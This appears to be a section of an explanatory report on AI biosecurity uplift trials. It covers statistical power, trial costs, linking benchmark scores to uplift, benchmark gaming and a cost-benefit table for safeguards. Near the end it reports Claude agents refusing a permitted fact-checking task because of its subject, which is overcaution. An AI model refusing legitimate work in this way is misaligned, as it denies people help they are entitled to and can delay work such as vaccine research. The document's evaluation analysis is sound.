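| Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift ratio | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 33% | 5 | 53 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | 526 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 130 |
| 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 481 |

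The first two rows use the success rate of the internet group in Active Site's trial, which had about 76 people per group. A trial of that size can detect a fivefold uplift, but reliably detecting a doubling would require about seven times as many people. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting. That threshold seems too high for a harm as serious as a pandemic, and the technicians could reach it only if all of them succeeded with AI.

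METR's author gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. From a baseline of 6.6%, a trial would need about 133 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting that gain, or about 80 per group for the usual 80% chance. A repeat of Active Site's trial at its original size could therefore be quite informative.

Showing that an effect is absent takes more people. Suppose AI makes no difference to the technicians, and the developer wants to rule out a gain of 10 points or more. With the same 95% reliability, it would need about 350 people per group. A developer that can recruit only 130 should say so beforehand and treat an unclear result as inconclusive.

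Having each technician do several experiments makes the estimate more precise, but ten experiments by one person are less useful than one experiment each by ten people. The same limit applied to the repeated ratings in Microsoft's translation test.

STREAM also calls for developers to disclose how long they had to interpret the results before release. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model four days later. That was enough time to correct the refusal problem, which SecureBio had reported earlier, but OpenAI would have had very little time to respond to a serious new finding in the final report.

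### Check the cheap test against an expensive one

Four new leading models came out while Active Site was running its trial, according to METR. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot run a months-long trial for each one. METR therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on every model predict real uplift.

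Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could share. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but models now surpass experts on most benchmarks within months. LAB-Bench, the most expensive of the three, was largely saturated by mid-2025. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder successor.

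Finding staff for such trials may be harder than funding them. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and METR's author thinks the field most lacks people who can organise this work.

To connect the two kinds of test, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. With a single benchmark, it could be as simple as

predicted uplift = *a* + *b* × score

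where researchers estimate *a* and *b* from past trials. In an invented example, models that scored 40%, 50% and 60% on a benchmark produced uplift ratios of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. Each extra point on the benchmark then corresponds to 0.03 of uplift. A new model that scores 65% has a predicted uplift of 1.75, and the prediction reaches 2 at a score of about 73%. The developer could run the benchmark on every model and pay for a trial only when the score approached 73%.

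Real data would be much noisier. Even the estimate that combined all the tasks in Active Site's trial had an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and almost any line would fit three estimates that imprecise. The paper's equation can also include many benchmarks, each with its own coefficient, and researchers cannot estimate five coefficients from four trials. At two trials a year, a reliable prediction could take many years.

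Including more models in each trial would speed up danger testing. An author at METR points out that giving participants access to another model adds little to the cost. But if everyone can use all the models, as in Active Site's trial, the researchers get only one combined result. Measuring each model separately requires a different group of participants for each, which adds recruiting costs.

Models may also improve on the benchmark without becoming more useful, especially if developers train them on similar questions. A translation system in the 2025 WMT evaluation ranked first for most languages when software scored its translations but much lower when people did. The same could happen with a biology benchmark, so researchers would need to keep checking the equation with new trials.

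A quicker option is to turn one step of a trial into a test. Rodriguez and colleagues studied how participants chose DNA components because the choice was essential to success, involved no manual work and was easy to check in the notebooks. Researchers can cheaply give each new model the same choice, using the novices' own badly worded questions. This can show whether a known mistake has disappeared, but not what novices would do with the better advice.

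### Acting on a warning or waiting for a trial

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give false reassurance when they use inadequate benchmarks and assume that attackers lack tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that at least one determined person could learn difficult practical chemistry, but not how many others tried and failed. Making a virus also requires different skills.

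People who want evidence of uplift first can point to Active Site's trial, where models that outscored virologists did not clearly help novices complete the main tasks. Peppin and colleagues' demand for a sound threat model also supports some restraint, because a developer that cannot explain how a high score leads to harm will struggle to choose the right protections. But the Singapore Consensus states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability", so waiting for proof means accepting an unknown risk.

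Much of this disagreement depends on how bad each mistake would be. As in the earlier calculation about virology tests, protections are worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds their cost divided by the harm they would prevent if it is.

Suppose the protections cost $1 million a month, mostly in blocked research, and after a benchmark warning the developer estimates a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. The developer then runs a trial that detects 95% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. If the trial finds no uplift, the estimate falls to about 0.3%. If it finds uplift, the estimate rises to 50%. The table shows whether protections are worthwhile at each of these estimates.

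| Monthly harm prevented | Chance of danger needed | After the benchmark warning (5%) | Trial finds no uplift (0.3%) | Trial finds uplift (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | 67% | No | No | No |
| $10 million | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| $100 million | 1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone thinking of the second row will want evidence of uplift before adding protections, while someone thinking of the third will want protections until a trial shows that they are unnecessary. The trial is useful to both because its result could change their decision. In the bottom row, where the risk of a pandemic may well belong, even a well-designed trial with a reassuring result is not enough to justify removing the protections, so the developer would need several kinds of evidence.

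False alarms also do harm. Turner asked a group of Claude agents to check the facts in the biosecurity review, but nearly every model Turner tried refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner eventually checked the review by hand. The harm here was small, but the same refusals could delay work on vaccines.

A METR author recommends building protections before a trial shows they are necessary. Filters can take months to develop, and early use lets developers find and correct needless refusals. Those corrections make the protections less burdensome, so a lower chance of danger is enough to justify them.

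The plan for two trials a year also assumes that a developer can tighten the safeguards after release. This is possible when customers use the model on the developer's own computers. If the developer lets people download the model, it cannot take back the copies or add protections to them, so any trial meant to affect the decision to release has to finish beforehand.
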